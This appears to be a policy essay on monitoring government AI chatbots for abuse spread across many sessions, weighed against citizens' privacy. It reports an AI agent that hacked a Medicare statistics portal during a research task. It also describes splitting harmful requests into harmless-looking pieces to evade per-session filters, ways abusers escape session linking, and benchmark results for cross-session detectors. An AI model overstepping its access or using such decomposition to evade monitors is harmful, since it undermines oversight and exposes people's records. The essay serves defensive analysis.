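# Monitoring for abuse across sessions in government AI services, and citizens' privacy

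## How abuse can be spread over many harmless-looking sessions

A government AI service is an assistant, usually a chatbot, that a public body uses to answer people's questions about matters such as benefits, tax and passports. Several governments launched one in 2026. Britain's GOV.UK Chat went live in May, and the government's announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026), reported that early demand was strongest for tax, driving and benefits. In September, the California Governor's Office (2026) announced the first live use of a prototype called AskCA, matching job seekers' skills to state jobs. Later that month, the US federal government launched America.gov.

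So far these assistants mostly provide information. America.gov can explain eligibility, fees and deadlines but cannot file anything, as Oberoi reported in *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (2026). The site promises that people will be able to complete forms, applications and renewals in one place by early 2027, according to Scribner's *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (2026).

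Some people will try to abuse a government AI service. The usual defence is a filter that checks each conversation separately and raises a flag, an unverified signal that something in it may be abusive. A patient person can get past that filter by spreading the work over many conversations that each look harmless. To catch them, the service needs cross-session monitoring, which is automated checking that compares or combines records from several conversations. But a government can only compare conversations it has kept in some form, and it can only link them if it can tell that they belong to the same person, device or scheme. It would therefore be keeping a record of what citizens asked their government, including questions about their debts, illnesses and immigration status.

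### What a single session leaves out

A session is one conversation with an AI service. The language model behind the service processes only the text it is given, so it has no information from earlier sessions unless the operator supplies it. A standard safety filter has the same limit because it scores each session separately.

A slow campaign is abuse spread over many sessions, and sometimes many accounts, so that each session looks harmless. For example, someone who wants to make a false benefits claim might ask a benefits assistant, over six weeks, what counts as savings, when a visiting partner counts as a member of the household, which papers prove the rent, and what happens if a payslip arrives late. Any claimant might ask any of these questions. Nobody reading one of the conversations would have grounds to stop it, and an assistant that refused to answer would be failing at its job.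 The answers show the person which false claims would pass only when they are combined.

A better filter for single sessions does not solve the problem, because it can use only the text of the session it checks. If the schemer's sessions, taken one at a time, look just like those of honest claimants, any such filter will flag both groups at the same rate. It can catch more schemers only by flagging proportionally more honest people.

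In practice, an abuser's sessions will probably differ a little from honest ones, and then combining them can help a lot. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that someone preparing a false claim is twice as likely as an honest claimant to ask a certain kind of question. One such session is almost no evidence of abuse, but ten from the same person, if the sessions are independent, give a combined ratio of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, which is strong evidence.

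That reasoning depends heavily on the assumption of independence, though. Someone with a messy separation and irregular wages will come back with ten odd questions because the same circumstances lie behind all of them. A welfare adviser asking on behalf of clients will produce an even stranger pattern, and adding up sessions makes both of these people stand out too.

### Measuring what a filter misses

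Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured the problem most directly in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*. They imagined an attacker who runs a weak model with no safeguards on their own computer and also has access to a strong commercial model that refuses harmful requests. The attacker asks the strong model smaller, innocent-looking questions and has the weak one assemble the answers.

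Testing this required questions that the weak model could not answer and the strong model would refuse. Existing test sets were either too easy or too mild. A small open model solved more than 90% of the tasks in one widely used set, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude model answered over 99.9% of the questions in another without refusing. So the researchers generated their own questions and kept only those that were hard, reliably refused, and answerable by a strong model with no safeguards. About one candidate in a hundred met all three criteria, leaving 50 multiple-choice questions in biology. A separate set of 15 covers cybersecurity.

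When the researchers asked the biology questions directly, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more than 90% of them. When the same questions were split into pieces, with at most twelve calls to the strong model per question, the attacker got 46.0% right using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 68.8% using o3. The weak model alone did little better than guessing. In a later revision, the share of correct answers with GPT-5 rose from 1.3% when it was asked directly to between 45% and 51% when the questions were split. The effect was smaller in cybersecurity, partly because the models refused fewer of those questions when asked directly.

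Breaking a hard question into parts works because it gets answers that the model would otherwise withhold, not because it helps the model think. When the researchers tested questions that the strong model was willing to answer outright, the piecemeal approach did worse than just asking.

Splitting a task into pieces was harder to detect than jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into answering a forbidden question outright. It was not dramatically more effective, and against several models the two scored about the same. Brown and colleagues ran a standard filter over the prompts one at a time and measured how often it ranked a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. The filter scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the pieces of a divided task. Monitors that kept a record of each user's most suspicious prompts scored 0.79 to 0.86.

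They therefore argue that detection needs memory across sessions, tied to a stable identifier such as an account login, so that the provider can attribute scattered queries to one user. They concede that a determined attacker could rotate between accounts, and suggest that providers might make throwaway identities harder to get, for example with stronger identity or payment checks. This is a commercial decision for a company selling access to a model, but a government that did the same would be asking people for identification before explaining housing benefit to them.

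The benefits assistant presents the same problem, in that it would presumably refuse if asked outright which false claims would pass, but will answer questions about savings rules. However, the benchmark is small, its users are simulated, and even the harmless questions in its subject are specialised. Abuse of the benefits assistant looks harder to measure and police, because a schemer's questions are ones the service answers every day. The benchmark's scores are therefore probably optimistic for a government that wants to do the same thing with its benefits assistant.

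### Slow campaigns on commercial models

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that it attributes to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. The attackers gave Claude tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. Their own software tracked the attack and collected results from multiple sessions, a record that a single-session filter does not have.

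Brown and colleagues, in their revised paper, cite this case as evidence that a provider can act on misuse of this kind through accounts. That seems fair, since Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It is much less clear that Anthropic detected the attackers by joining evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic says only that the "sustained nature" of the attack triggered detection, which could describe a monitor that adds up suspicion over many sessions or something closer to a traffic counter. At its peak the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is far easier to notice than a person asking about rent every few days.

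Anthropic's next large account of misuse, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), has clearer examples. It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including four groups developing software for weapons who divided their work over many sessions to conceal its purpose. One was a cell in northern Yemen working on guided rockets. Safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests but let others through, and the cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success.

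A separate Iranian actor was building phishing pages and malware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards "performed less consistently" once the actor split the work across later, smaller sessions. This is close to the benchmark result, but with a real adversary. The actor also used free accounts in 16 separate single-user organisations, so monitoring any one account would have revealed only part of the activity. A provider that doesn't already know which accounts belong together has to compare conversations across its users to find such a group, and nearly all of those users have done nothing wrong.

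These cases show that slow campaigns exist, but not how common they are. Anthropic chose them because they were notable and describes them as untypical of misuse in general, and the list can't include campaigns that nobody noticed.

### Which abuses matter to a government service

The abuses that matter here are those for which the government's own service is useful, since few people will go to a benefits chatbot for help with a missile.

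Preparing fraud is the obvious example. The sample questions in the British announcement of GOV.UK Chat include "What is Pension Credit and would I get it?", and Scribner quotes a line from America.gov that tells users, "The more specific you get, the better we answer". Services like these encourage people to try out different circumstances. Someone whose mother might move in may ask how that would affect their payments, and someone planning to claim falsely that their mother has moved in may ask the same question, word for word.

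Another kind of abuse, probing for other people's records, becomes possible only once an assistant can open records. A campaign might consist of small questions about many people, none of which would look like a breach by itself. Attackers plainly want this kind of data. In one intrusion that Anthropic describes, an actor it ties to Russian espionage took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. The actor used stolen credentials and no public chatbot was involved, so the case doesn't show how attackers would get records from an assistant.

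AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can also automate misuse. Spreading fraud over many sessions used to take a person weeks of typing. An agent can open hundreds of sessions at whatever pace attracts the least notice. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

An agent can also cause trouble without anyone intending it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal and reached non-public files, as Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent was working on a health research task. The portal is a statistics site, but the same thing could happen to an assistant connected to government systems. A monitor looking for signs of a malicious user might find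 none, because there might be no such user. It would also have to handle agents that citizens legitimately send to fill in their forms.

No slow campaign against a citizen-facing government assistant has come to light. News coverage of misuse of America.gov has focused on pranks and politics. *The US government's new AI chatbot gives Minecraft's end poem a bureaucratic twist* (Dent, 2026) described how the chatbot would rewrite the game's closing poem and then deny having done so. Scribner noted that at launch the chatbot contradicted some of President Trump's claims, including about who won the 2020 election, and that it later began declining some political questions.

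This absence is weak evidence that nothing is happening. Both reports date from the week America.gov launched, coverage of one American site reveals little about assistants elsewhere, and session-by-session checks would probably miss a slow campaign. For now, though, anyone proposing to monitor citizens' conversations for slow campaigns is arguing by analogy from commercial models.

### Why not just use another model?

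A good objection to monitoring for abuse across sessions is that attackers may have little reason to use a government chatbot. Someone who wants an AI's help with something harmful can get it from a commercial assistant or from an open model, whose weights anyone can download and run privately. Those are more flexible than a government chatbot, and the user leaves no trail with the authorities.

For general harmful help, the evidence mostly supports the objection. Attackers do use commercial models, and Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. The Government Accountability Office, the audit body of the US Congress, reports in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) that it worked around the safeguards of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini and got usable information for planning attacks from each in less than twelve hours.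 Brown and colleagues cite an estimate that open models have historically trailed commercial ones by at least six months, but that gap has been closing, and removing an open model's safeguards is cheap. A government that watched every citizen's questions to catch people seeking this sort of help would miss most of them, because they would be using other models.

America.gov runs on Grok and Gemini and doesn't require an account, Scribner reports. Someone banned by the commercial providers could therefore use it to regain access to the same models, free and anonymously. The video-game poem suggests that its limits on subject matter were loose at launch. But the natural remedy is to restrict the assistant to government business, and a filter can do that within each session, without tracking anyone across sessions.

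The objection also applies well to the running example, as long as the assistant only provides information. According to America.gov, all its answers come from official government websites, with links. Any decent chatbot can read the same pages. A careful fraudster would do better to ask one of those chatbots, and the government would not see the questions even if it monitored its own assistant perfectly.

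Brown and colleagues point out that even an attacker with an equally good model can gain from a provider's deployment if the provider has connected it to private data or tools that the attacker cannot reach directly. An assistant that can look up a claim, accept a form or update an address is such a deployment. Its responses to a draft application could reveal something about the unpublished checks behind it, and it could disclose what the agency holds about a named person. Commercial and open models are no substitute, because they have no access to the person's file. When services move from answering questions to handling applications, as America.gov plans to by early 2027, the objection that attackers could use another model becomes much weaker for fraud and record probing, though it still holds for weapons and malware.

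An assistant that acts on a file has to know whose file it is, so its users will have identified themselves. The abuses that an attacker can commit only through such an assistant are therefore mostly committed under an identity the agency already has, and a monitor can follow that one account without reading anyone else's conversations. Attackers have the least reason to use a service that answers anonymous questions about the rules, and a monitor would have to read everyone's sessions to find them there. Following one account is not enough when a ring works through many stolen or borrowed identities, because each account has a real person's name on it and shows only a small part of the scheme.

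## What must be kept and linked before sessions can be compared

A monitor needs a record of each session and a way to link the records, and a service can easily have one without the other. A log of login names and times links sessions very well, but without the text there is almost nothing to compare. Anonymous transcripts provide the text, but a monitor can link them only by looking for conversations that resemble each other, which means reading everybody's.

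To some extent, the more a service knows about which sessions came from the same user, the less it needs to keep from each session. If it knows that ten sessions came from one account, it may need to keep only a number for each, such as a filter's score for how suspicious the session looked. If it doesn't know who any of its users are, it needs the text of their sessions.

### What America.gov keeps

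According to the privacy notice above America.gov's chat box, quoted in FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together* (2026), the site's "AI providers do not retain your prompts or responses". The site itself may cache its answers for up to two hours, storing each under a hash of the question rather than the question's text.

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a text. The same text always produces the same hash, changing one letter produces a completely different one, and there is no practical way to run the calculation backwards. A cache is a temporary store of answers. When someone types "How do I renew my passport?", the site can compute the question's hash and look for a match among those from the last two hours. If it finds one, it can return the stored answer without running the model again.

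A cache of hashed questions that soon expire is close to useless for comparing sessions. The hash of "How do I renew a passport?" looks nothing like the hash of the same question worded differently, so the cache can show that two people typed identical words but not that they asked much the same thing. If a person spreads questions over six weeks, each entry will also have expired long before the next question.

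The cache is not perfectly private, though. Anyone who held the hashes could hash a long list of likely questions and look for matches, which would work for common questions but not for long personal ones. The answers are presumably readable while stored, and an answer about appealing a deportation order reveals much about the question. But the notice describes no link between a cached answer and the person who received it.

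The notice covers what the AI providers retain and how the cache works, and it discloses that the site may use a person's approximate location. It does not cover the government's own server logs, so other records may exist. FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* (2026) reports that the site's infrastructure is hosted by the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to other federal agencies. Web servers commonly log the time and network address of each request. When the site launched, FedScoop asked the White House for more detail on privacy and got no immediate answer.

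### What other services keep

Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs GOV.UK Chat, keeps far more. According to its *GOV.UK Chat* privacy notice, which dates from an iPhone test in October 2025, people sign in through GOV.UK One Login, the government's shared login. GDS gives each user a code and stores their conversations together under it. Users can clear the history from their phone, but the conversations stay on GDS's servers for 12 months. Freelance Informer, a trade site, reports the same retention period and kind of code for the version the public now uses.

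These records are pseudonymous data. A code replaces each person's name, but someone who knows which code belongs to which login can tie a record back to the person.

GOV.UK Chat therefore already has both of the things a monitor needs, mostly for reasons unrelated to abuse. The code lets people continue an old conversation. GDS also wants to know how people use the service, and GDS (2026) describes making it available without publicity from 26 March so that staff could observe real use before the announcement in May. Detecting and investigating "dangerous or malicious use" is on the list of purposes too, and GDS says it uses "limited data" for this. It doesn't specify which data, or whether anyone compares one session with another. (Whether the law lets a government keep such records, and reuse them, is a matter for later sections.)

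USAi, a platform that gives federal employees access to several companies' models, logs still more. GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy* lists names, email addresses, prompts, responses, uploaded documents, IP addresses and clicks. Each agency's administrators can read that agency's logs for "a limited period of time", which GSA does not define, before the system deletes them. GSA says it uses names and contact details for purposes that include monitoring for prohibited uses, and agencies may use the logs for audits.

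Accountability is a decent reason to keep officials' prompts, but not citizens' prompts. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies shield their decisions from oversight if they don't record their dealings with AI. But a person asking about housing benefit isn't making a decision on the public's behalf, so nobody needs a transcript to hold them to account.

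Commercial providers fall in between. Kagi is a search company whose assistant passes users' questions to outside models, and its *LLMs & Privacy* lists those providers' terms. Anthropic keeps this traffic for 30 days and flagged prompts for two years. OpenAI also keeps the traffic for 30 days.

The longer a log is kept, the slower the campaign a monitor can catch. Suppose, using the previous section's invented numbers, that each odd question doubles the odds that someone is preparing a false claim, and that the person asks one a week for ten weeks. A 12-month log would hold all ten questions, for a combined ratio of 1,024. A 30-day log would never hold more than five, so the ratio couldn't exceed $2^5 = 32$. A two-hour cache would hold only one at a time. The person can make detection harder in any of these cases by asking less often, although someone who needs the money soon may not want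 to wait.

Anthropic's two-year retention of flagged prompts is of limited help in detecting a slow campaign, because filters don't flag most of the sessions involved. An operator with a short retention period can still track behavior across sessions by keeping a running score for each account and deleting the text. "We delete your conversations after 30 days" is therefore only a partial assurance, since the service may keep updating a person's suspicion score after it deletes the conversations.

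Kagi also says that it sets no identifiers for the providers, so all of its users look like one customer to Anthropic or OpenAI. The same is true of a government chatbot that calls a commercial model, unless it passes on a code for each user. In the cases described earlier, Anthropic could ban accounts because it could see them individually. It has no such view of GOV.UK Chat, which runs on Claude but in cloud accounts that GDS controls. GDS says that Anthropic neither stores the data nor has access to it. If America.gov's suppliers retain nothing, they can't compare its sessions either. The government would have to do any cross-session monitoring of these services itself, using its own records.

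### Ways to link sessions

An identifier is anything that lets a service link sessions. The table runs roughly from the strongest to the weakest.

| Identifier | How the service gets it | How an abuser escapes it | Innocent people it wrongly joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified login | The person proves their identity with documents and a records check | Steals, buys or borrows someone else's login | A claimant and the relative or adviser who uses the claimant's login |
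| Unverified account | The person registers an email address | Registers another address | Couples who share an email address |
| Cookie | The site stores a code in the browser, which sends it back on later visits | Deletes it, opens a private window or changes browser | Everyone who uses the same browser on a family or library computer |
| Device fingerprint | A script reads details such as screen size, processor and installed components | Changes device, or uses software that falsifies the details | People with identical devices, such as a row of library computers |
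| IP address (the network address a reply goes to) | It arrives with every request | Uses a VPN, which relays traffic through another address, or changes network | Households, libraries, advice centres and many customers of one mobile operator |
| Similar content | A program compares the conversations themselves | Has a language model reword the questions | Anyone with the same problem, or who copied a question from the same leaflet |

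This order is more reliable for honest people than for abusers. Anyone can replace most of the identifiers below a verified login in a few minutes, but honest people have no reason to. A claimant who comes back ten times about the same messy separation will probably keep the same cookie throughout. An abuser who knows about private browsing can look like ten different people. Much of the linking from weak identifiers will therefore involve people whom nobody had a reason to watch. Weak identifiers are still useful for catching careless abusers, of whom there are plenty, but a service shouldn't rely on a cookie to find the patient and organised people who are the reason for comparing sessions.

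Shared connections cause the worst false links. Staff at an advice centre might see eight benefit claimants a day and look something up on the assistant for each of them. Linking those sessions by IP address would turn them into one user who, in six weeks, asks about 240 people's savings, partners and missing payslips. A monitor like those Brown and colleagues tested would pick out the worst few questions from all 240 people's cases and count them against the centre. The same thing happens at libraries, and people who have no computer at home can't easily avoid it.

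A verified login mostly solves this problem, but it has drawbacks. People must identify themselves before they can ask anything, and they may not want their sessions linked, even accurately. Somebody who asks about bankruptcy in March and a spouse's visa in June may not mind asking either question but still object to an agency keeping both under one name.

Similar content is the odd one out, because it doesn't depend on knowing anything about the person. It can therefore reach a ring that uses a new account every time. Rewording the questions offers only partial cover, too, since a program that compares meaning may still notice that forty accounts all wanted the same obscure facts about savings rules. The trouble is that when the savings rules change, thousands of honest people will want those facts in the same week. And the program can only find the forty by keeping and reading the conversations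 of the thousands. (Some cryptographic methods can limit repeated use without showing who the user is, and they belong with the designs that need less data.)

### Login.gov

In practice, a service can collect several of these identifiers at once. Login.gov, the federal sign-in service that GSA runs, collects most of them.

GSA's *Login.gov Privacy Impact Assessment* (March 2026) describes two levels of account. The basic one requires an email address, a password and a second factor, such as a code sent to a phone. GSA does not try to establish who the person is and presumes that these details are pseudonymous. For services that need proof of identity, Login.gov also collects a name, address, date of birth, Social Security number and identity document, sometimes with a selfie, and checks them against outside records. A user who is "signed in with Login.gov" could therefore belong in either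 of the first two rows of the table, depending on which level the agency asked for.

Login.gov assigns each user a master code, which it doesn't share with agencies for sign-in, and gives each agency the user visits a different code for that person. Two agencies therefore couldn't tell which users they have in common by comparing only their lists of codes.

Separate codes protect users less than they appear to, because Login.gov also sends each agency the user's email address, with the user's consent, so that the agency can recognise the person next time. Two agencies could match their users by email address. If an agency requires verified identity, it may also receive the name, date of birth and Social Security number. GSA also lists a device fingerprint, generated by an outside company's script, among the data agencies receive about verified users. Separate codes make accidental matching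 less likely, but they would not stop two agencies that wanted to match their users and had permission to do so.

GSA doesn't need any matching to see which agencies a person has used Login.gov to reach. Authorised staff can look up the code behind an email address or phone number and produce a report showing those agencies and the user's latest sign-in. Login.gov encrypts most other personal details so that staff can't read them without the user's password, and it logs what staff do. But GSA reserves the right to share some or all of the data with other agencies and with fraud-prevention companies when it needs to detect or investigate suspected fraud. A list of the agencies someone has dealt with can be revealing by itself, even though none of this data is conversation text.

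Login.gov also collects data to catch impostors, including IP address, location, processor, screen resolution, and how the person types and moves the mouse. The anti-fraud team may keep its data for up to a year, or longer during an investigation. For device fingerprints and typing behaviour, GSA gives the retention period as "until business use ceases", which sets no date. GSA may soon collect more. *Login-dot-gov explores more device fingerprinting to combat fraud, AI agents and bots* (Will, 2026) reported in August that the agency has been researching the market for extra fraud and bot detection, including device fingerprinting.

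In September, Kimery (2026) reported in *Login.gov adds persistent browser ID as government pushes universal federal sign-on* that Login.gov had begun giving browsers another identifier, a persistent code, and attaching it to analytics that include IP addresses and device data. GSA's March assessment doesn't mention the code. After America.gov launched, Kimery (2026) contrasted the code with the new site's privacy pledge in *America.gov launches with privacy pledge as Login.gov code raises tracking questions*.

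How much this code can link depends on when Login.gov sets it. According to ClawBeat's *Privacy is a promise. Mechanism is the reality* (2026), Login.gov sets the cookie before anyone signs in, and it lasts twenty years, but this is an unverified summary of a forum post, so it is weak evidence. If it is right, the code could connect several accounts opened in one browser. That would help catch someone using many stolen identities, but people sharing a public library's computer would produce much the same pattern.

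Many more people will soon have a Login.gov account. In memorandum M-26-18, *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services*, Vought (2026) told agencies to offer Login.gov wherever individuals sign in to a public website. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies. Services that OMB designates as high-impact have one year from 31 August 2026 to do this, and other services have two. An agency that can't comply may file a notice explaining why. Agencies may keep other logins for people whom Login.gov serves badly or who already rely on them, but they must phase out the rest.

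The memorandum doesn't require agencies to add a login to pages that work without one, and Vought tells them to avoid "friction that is unjustified by the risk profile" of a service. It also doesn't cover websites that serve only organisations or people acting for someone else. Where a site also serves people acting for themselves, the agency can choose whether to offer Login.gov to representatives. This is sensible, but it may leave some advisers and relatives without a proper login of their own, and some of them will use the login of the person they are helping. The device, IP address and typing will then not be the account holder's, and a fraud check could easily wrongly flag the account as stolen.

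This matters for America.gov because not everything it will offer will be anonymous. Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026) points out that although speakers at the launch stressed that nobody needs to sign in, Executive Order 14432, which the president signed at the same event, makes Login.gov the site's authentication service. Mary Bati, the chief information officer of the National Design Studio, which launched the site, has called the integration "one of the biggest things" about its second phase. She told Fed Gov Today, as FedScoop reported, that people will arrive at America.gov, sign in through Login.gov and then reach services such as Medicare or Social Security. She expected online passport applications to start appearing in December 2026 and most Americans to be able to use them by the end of 2027.

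A passport application needs a name on it, but the chat that leads up to it doesn't. If the America.gov login covers the chat as well as the application, the site will have a strong way to link sessions. Whether it also has anything to compare will depend on what the government decides to log.

The separate codes would then protect people's privacy less than they do now. Login.gov issues one code per agency, which makes sense when people visit agencies one at a time. On America.gov, they can ask about Medicare, a tax debt and a green card in the same box. If Login.gov treats the site as a single agency, one code will cover all three subjects.

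## How detectors gather evidence across sessions

Once a service has records and can link them, it needs a way to turn many weak hints of abuse into a flag. An account-level detector adds up evidence about one account over time, while a cross-account detector groups similar conversations from many accounts and evaluates the group as a whole. Researchers published working examples of both in 2026, with enough detail to work out what data a service would have to store to run them. None of their tests used conversations from a government service, so the scores are more useful for comparing the designs than for predicting how well any of them would catch a false benefits claim.

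### Ticking off components

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, describe an account-level detector that breaks attacks into components. Before it runs, experts list the components someone would need to carry out each attack they are worried about. A language model then checks the assistant's output in each session and marks every component on the list as 1 if the session supplied it and 0 if it did not, producing a row of bits for that session.

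Magnet merges the rows from all of an account's sessions with a logical OR, which gives a 1 wherever at least one of the rows has a 1. If $v_1$, $v_2$ and so on are the rows, the account's total is

$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor v_3 \lor \dots$$

When an account has collected a large enough share of the components of any one attack, Magnet flags it. The operator chooses the share.

In an invented example, a future benefits assistant can draft documents and fill in forms, and the agency's fraud staff list four components of a false rent claim.

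| | Explanation of accepted proofs of rent | Draft tenancy agreement | Draft landlord's letter | Completed claim form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Account total | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After session 3, the account has three of the four components. The explanation repeated in that session did not add to the count. If the agency had set the threshold at three quarters, Magnet would now flag the account, even though no single session supplied more than two components.

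The model reads only the assistant's side of the conversation. Isak and Dressman argue that people can easily invent an innocent reason for asking, but it is much harder to disguise what the assistant gave them. However, an honest tenant with an informal landlord might need the same documents as a fraudster, and nothing in the assistant's replies would distinguish the two.

Some innocent people are less likely to be flagged when evidence is merged with OR than when suspicion is added up. If a claimant asks ten questions about the same separation and they all yield the same component, they fill only one bit. But the bits never switch off. Isak and Dressman count this as a strength, because an attacker can't wait for earlier evidence to expire. However, a claimant who moves house and changes jobs a few times will also slowly fill in the list, and a welfare adviser who uses one account for many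 clients could fill it in a few weeks. An agency could clear the bits every year or so, but it would then miss the most patient attackers.

Between sessions, the service has to keep only an account identifier and the merged row. The row takes four bits in the example, and a list of 200 components would fit in 25 bytes. The service can delete the text of a session as soon as the model has filled in the row. Isak and Dressman aimed to catch abuse efficiently rather than to protect privacy, but their design would allow a service to store very little about what anyone asked.

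In practice, an agency would be tempted to keep more. Staff reviewing a flag would see that the account has three of four components but would have no way to check this. If the model had wrongly ticked the tenancy agreement, the mistake would stay on the account undetected. When fraud staff added a new attack to the list, they couldn't apply it to past sessions. An agency can't solve these problems by keeping text only for flagged accounts, because by the time Magnet flags an account, the text of the earlier sessions is already gone.

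### Magnet's test results

Isak and Dressman first tested whether harmful tasks succeed more often when spread over separate sessions. Across nine commercial models, these tasks succeeded 37.4% of the time on average, compared with 18.7% when they put everything in a single prompt.

They then tested Magnet on 336 scenarios, balanced between attacks and harmless activity. The harmless material came from a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations and from failed attack attempts. They compared Magnet with two other detectors. One judged each session separately. The other compressed a user's history by picking out the 20 most suspicious messages, which it gave to a model for a single verdict. All three detectors used the same language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash.

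Recall is the share of real abuse that a detector catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is an average of precision and recall that stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector can't score well by flagging everybody or only the most blatant case.

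| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| Compressed history | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% (implied by the other two scores) | 84.0% |

Most of the improvement came from having any memory across sessions. Moving from separate sessions to a compressed history raised recall by 27 points, and using Magnet instead raised it by another three. The published scores are consistent with a test of 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios, in which Magnet would have caught 126 attacks and the compressed history 121, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

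The same arithmetic implies that Magnet wrongly flagged about six of the 168 harmless scenarios, a false positive rate (the share of innocent cases that a detector flags) of roughly 3.6%. On a national service, that rate would mean flagging many innocent people. F1 largely hides this. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids F1 because it changes with how common abuse is in the test, and abuse is far more common in benchmarks than in real life. The paper instead reports recall at a fixed limit on false positives.

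Isak and Dressman also argue that Magnet is harder to confuse. Adding harmless sessions to the attackers' histories made little difference to any of the three detectors. When they padded the histories with repeated material, the compressed history's recall fell from 59% with no repetition to 43% at 25 copies, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. But the two tied at five copies, and the compressed history led by nine points at fifteen. Magnet's recall shouldn't have fallen at all, because repeating material doesn't change the result of a logical OR. The drop, which was 11 points at its largest, presumably reflects chance or inconsistency in how the language model filled in the bits, and it makes the three-point lead in the main test look even less secure. The compressed history's weakness at 20 and 25 copies looks real, though, since it trailed by more than 20 points both times.

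Isak and Dressman acknowledge three limits. The test covered only two kinds of harm, phishing and incendiary devices. It also gave each attacker a single user ID, so it doesn't show what happens when someone opens a second account. Isak and Dressman suggest tracking payment details, device fingerprints or IP addresses instead, but on a public service, people sharing computers or using advice centres would make those identifiers unreliable. Finally, Magnet can catch only attacks that an expert has listed in advance.

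Magnet also has a problem specific to government, because it works best when innocent people rarely need the components on its list. An assistant that only explains the rules gives everyone the same explanations, so the bit for "knows which documents prove rent" would be 1 for a large share of tenants. On the information services that governments run today, very few components would distinguish a schemer from anyone else.

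OR would have more kinds of actions to combine once assistants could draft documents or open records, but it still wouldn't count repeated actions. Someone probing for other people's records might make one small enquiry about each of 300 people. If the list has a bit for "received details about another person", the first enquiry sets it to 1 and the next 299 change nothing. A counter would catch this better and would also need almost no storage.

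### What more text adds

If keeping a few bits per account loses too much, a service could keep the full sessions and have a capable model read them. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested that idea with CSTM-Bench, a benchmark of 54 scenarios with about twenty sessions each. The detector receives sessions that are already grouped, so the benchmark tests how well the detector judges evidence, not how well a service can link sessions.

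Of the 54 scenarios, 26 contain attacks, 14 are ordinary work, and 14 are innocent activity that resembles an attack, such as a long run of routine approvals followed by a request for one more. A second version of the benchmark is harder because another model reworded the attackers' messages so that individual sessions would look innocent.

Azarafrooz compared three detectors, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. One judged each session separately, one read the complete log of all the sessions in order, and one read a buffer of at most 50 messages. To fill the buffer, a program turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then measures how far the message is from examples of permitted requests and keeps it if it is far enough away. When the buffer overflows, the program merges entries that resemble each other. The model reads the original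 wording of the remaining messages, not their embeddings.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Attacks caught after rewording | False alarms on ordinary work | False alarms on attack-shaped innocent activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Complete log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| 50-message buffer | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

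The detector with the complete log had every message that the others had, but it caught the fewest attacks in both versions. The longest log filled less than 15% of the text that the model can take in at once, so the detector didn't run out of room. Azarafrooz suggests that the attack gets lost among the harmless messages, which seems plausible. If this is right, a government would have a weaker argument that its detectors need it to keep full transcripts.

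The buffer may still intrude on privacy, because it keeps the actual words of the messages that differ most from what people normally ask. On a benefits assistant, those could well include the most personal things anyone typed.

The last column matters most for a public service, because the claimants most at risk of a false flag are those whose honest questions form an unusual pattern. Every detector did worse on this kind of activity than on ordinary work, and even the buffer raised a false alarm in three of 14 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 48%. Azarafrooz warns that all the results are only directional, because the scenarios are synthetic, the models all come from one company and nobody tuned the prompts. The results therefore suggest how the three detectors rank, but the exact percentages mean very little.

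Isak and Dressman modelled their compressed history on this buffer, but theirs held 20 messages instead of 50. It also ranked messages by similarity to descriptions of known attacks, while Azarafrooz's program looks for messages that are unlike permitted ones. Magnet narrowly beat Isak and Dressman's version, but nobody has compared Magnet directly with Azarafrooz's.

### Grouping conversations from many accounts

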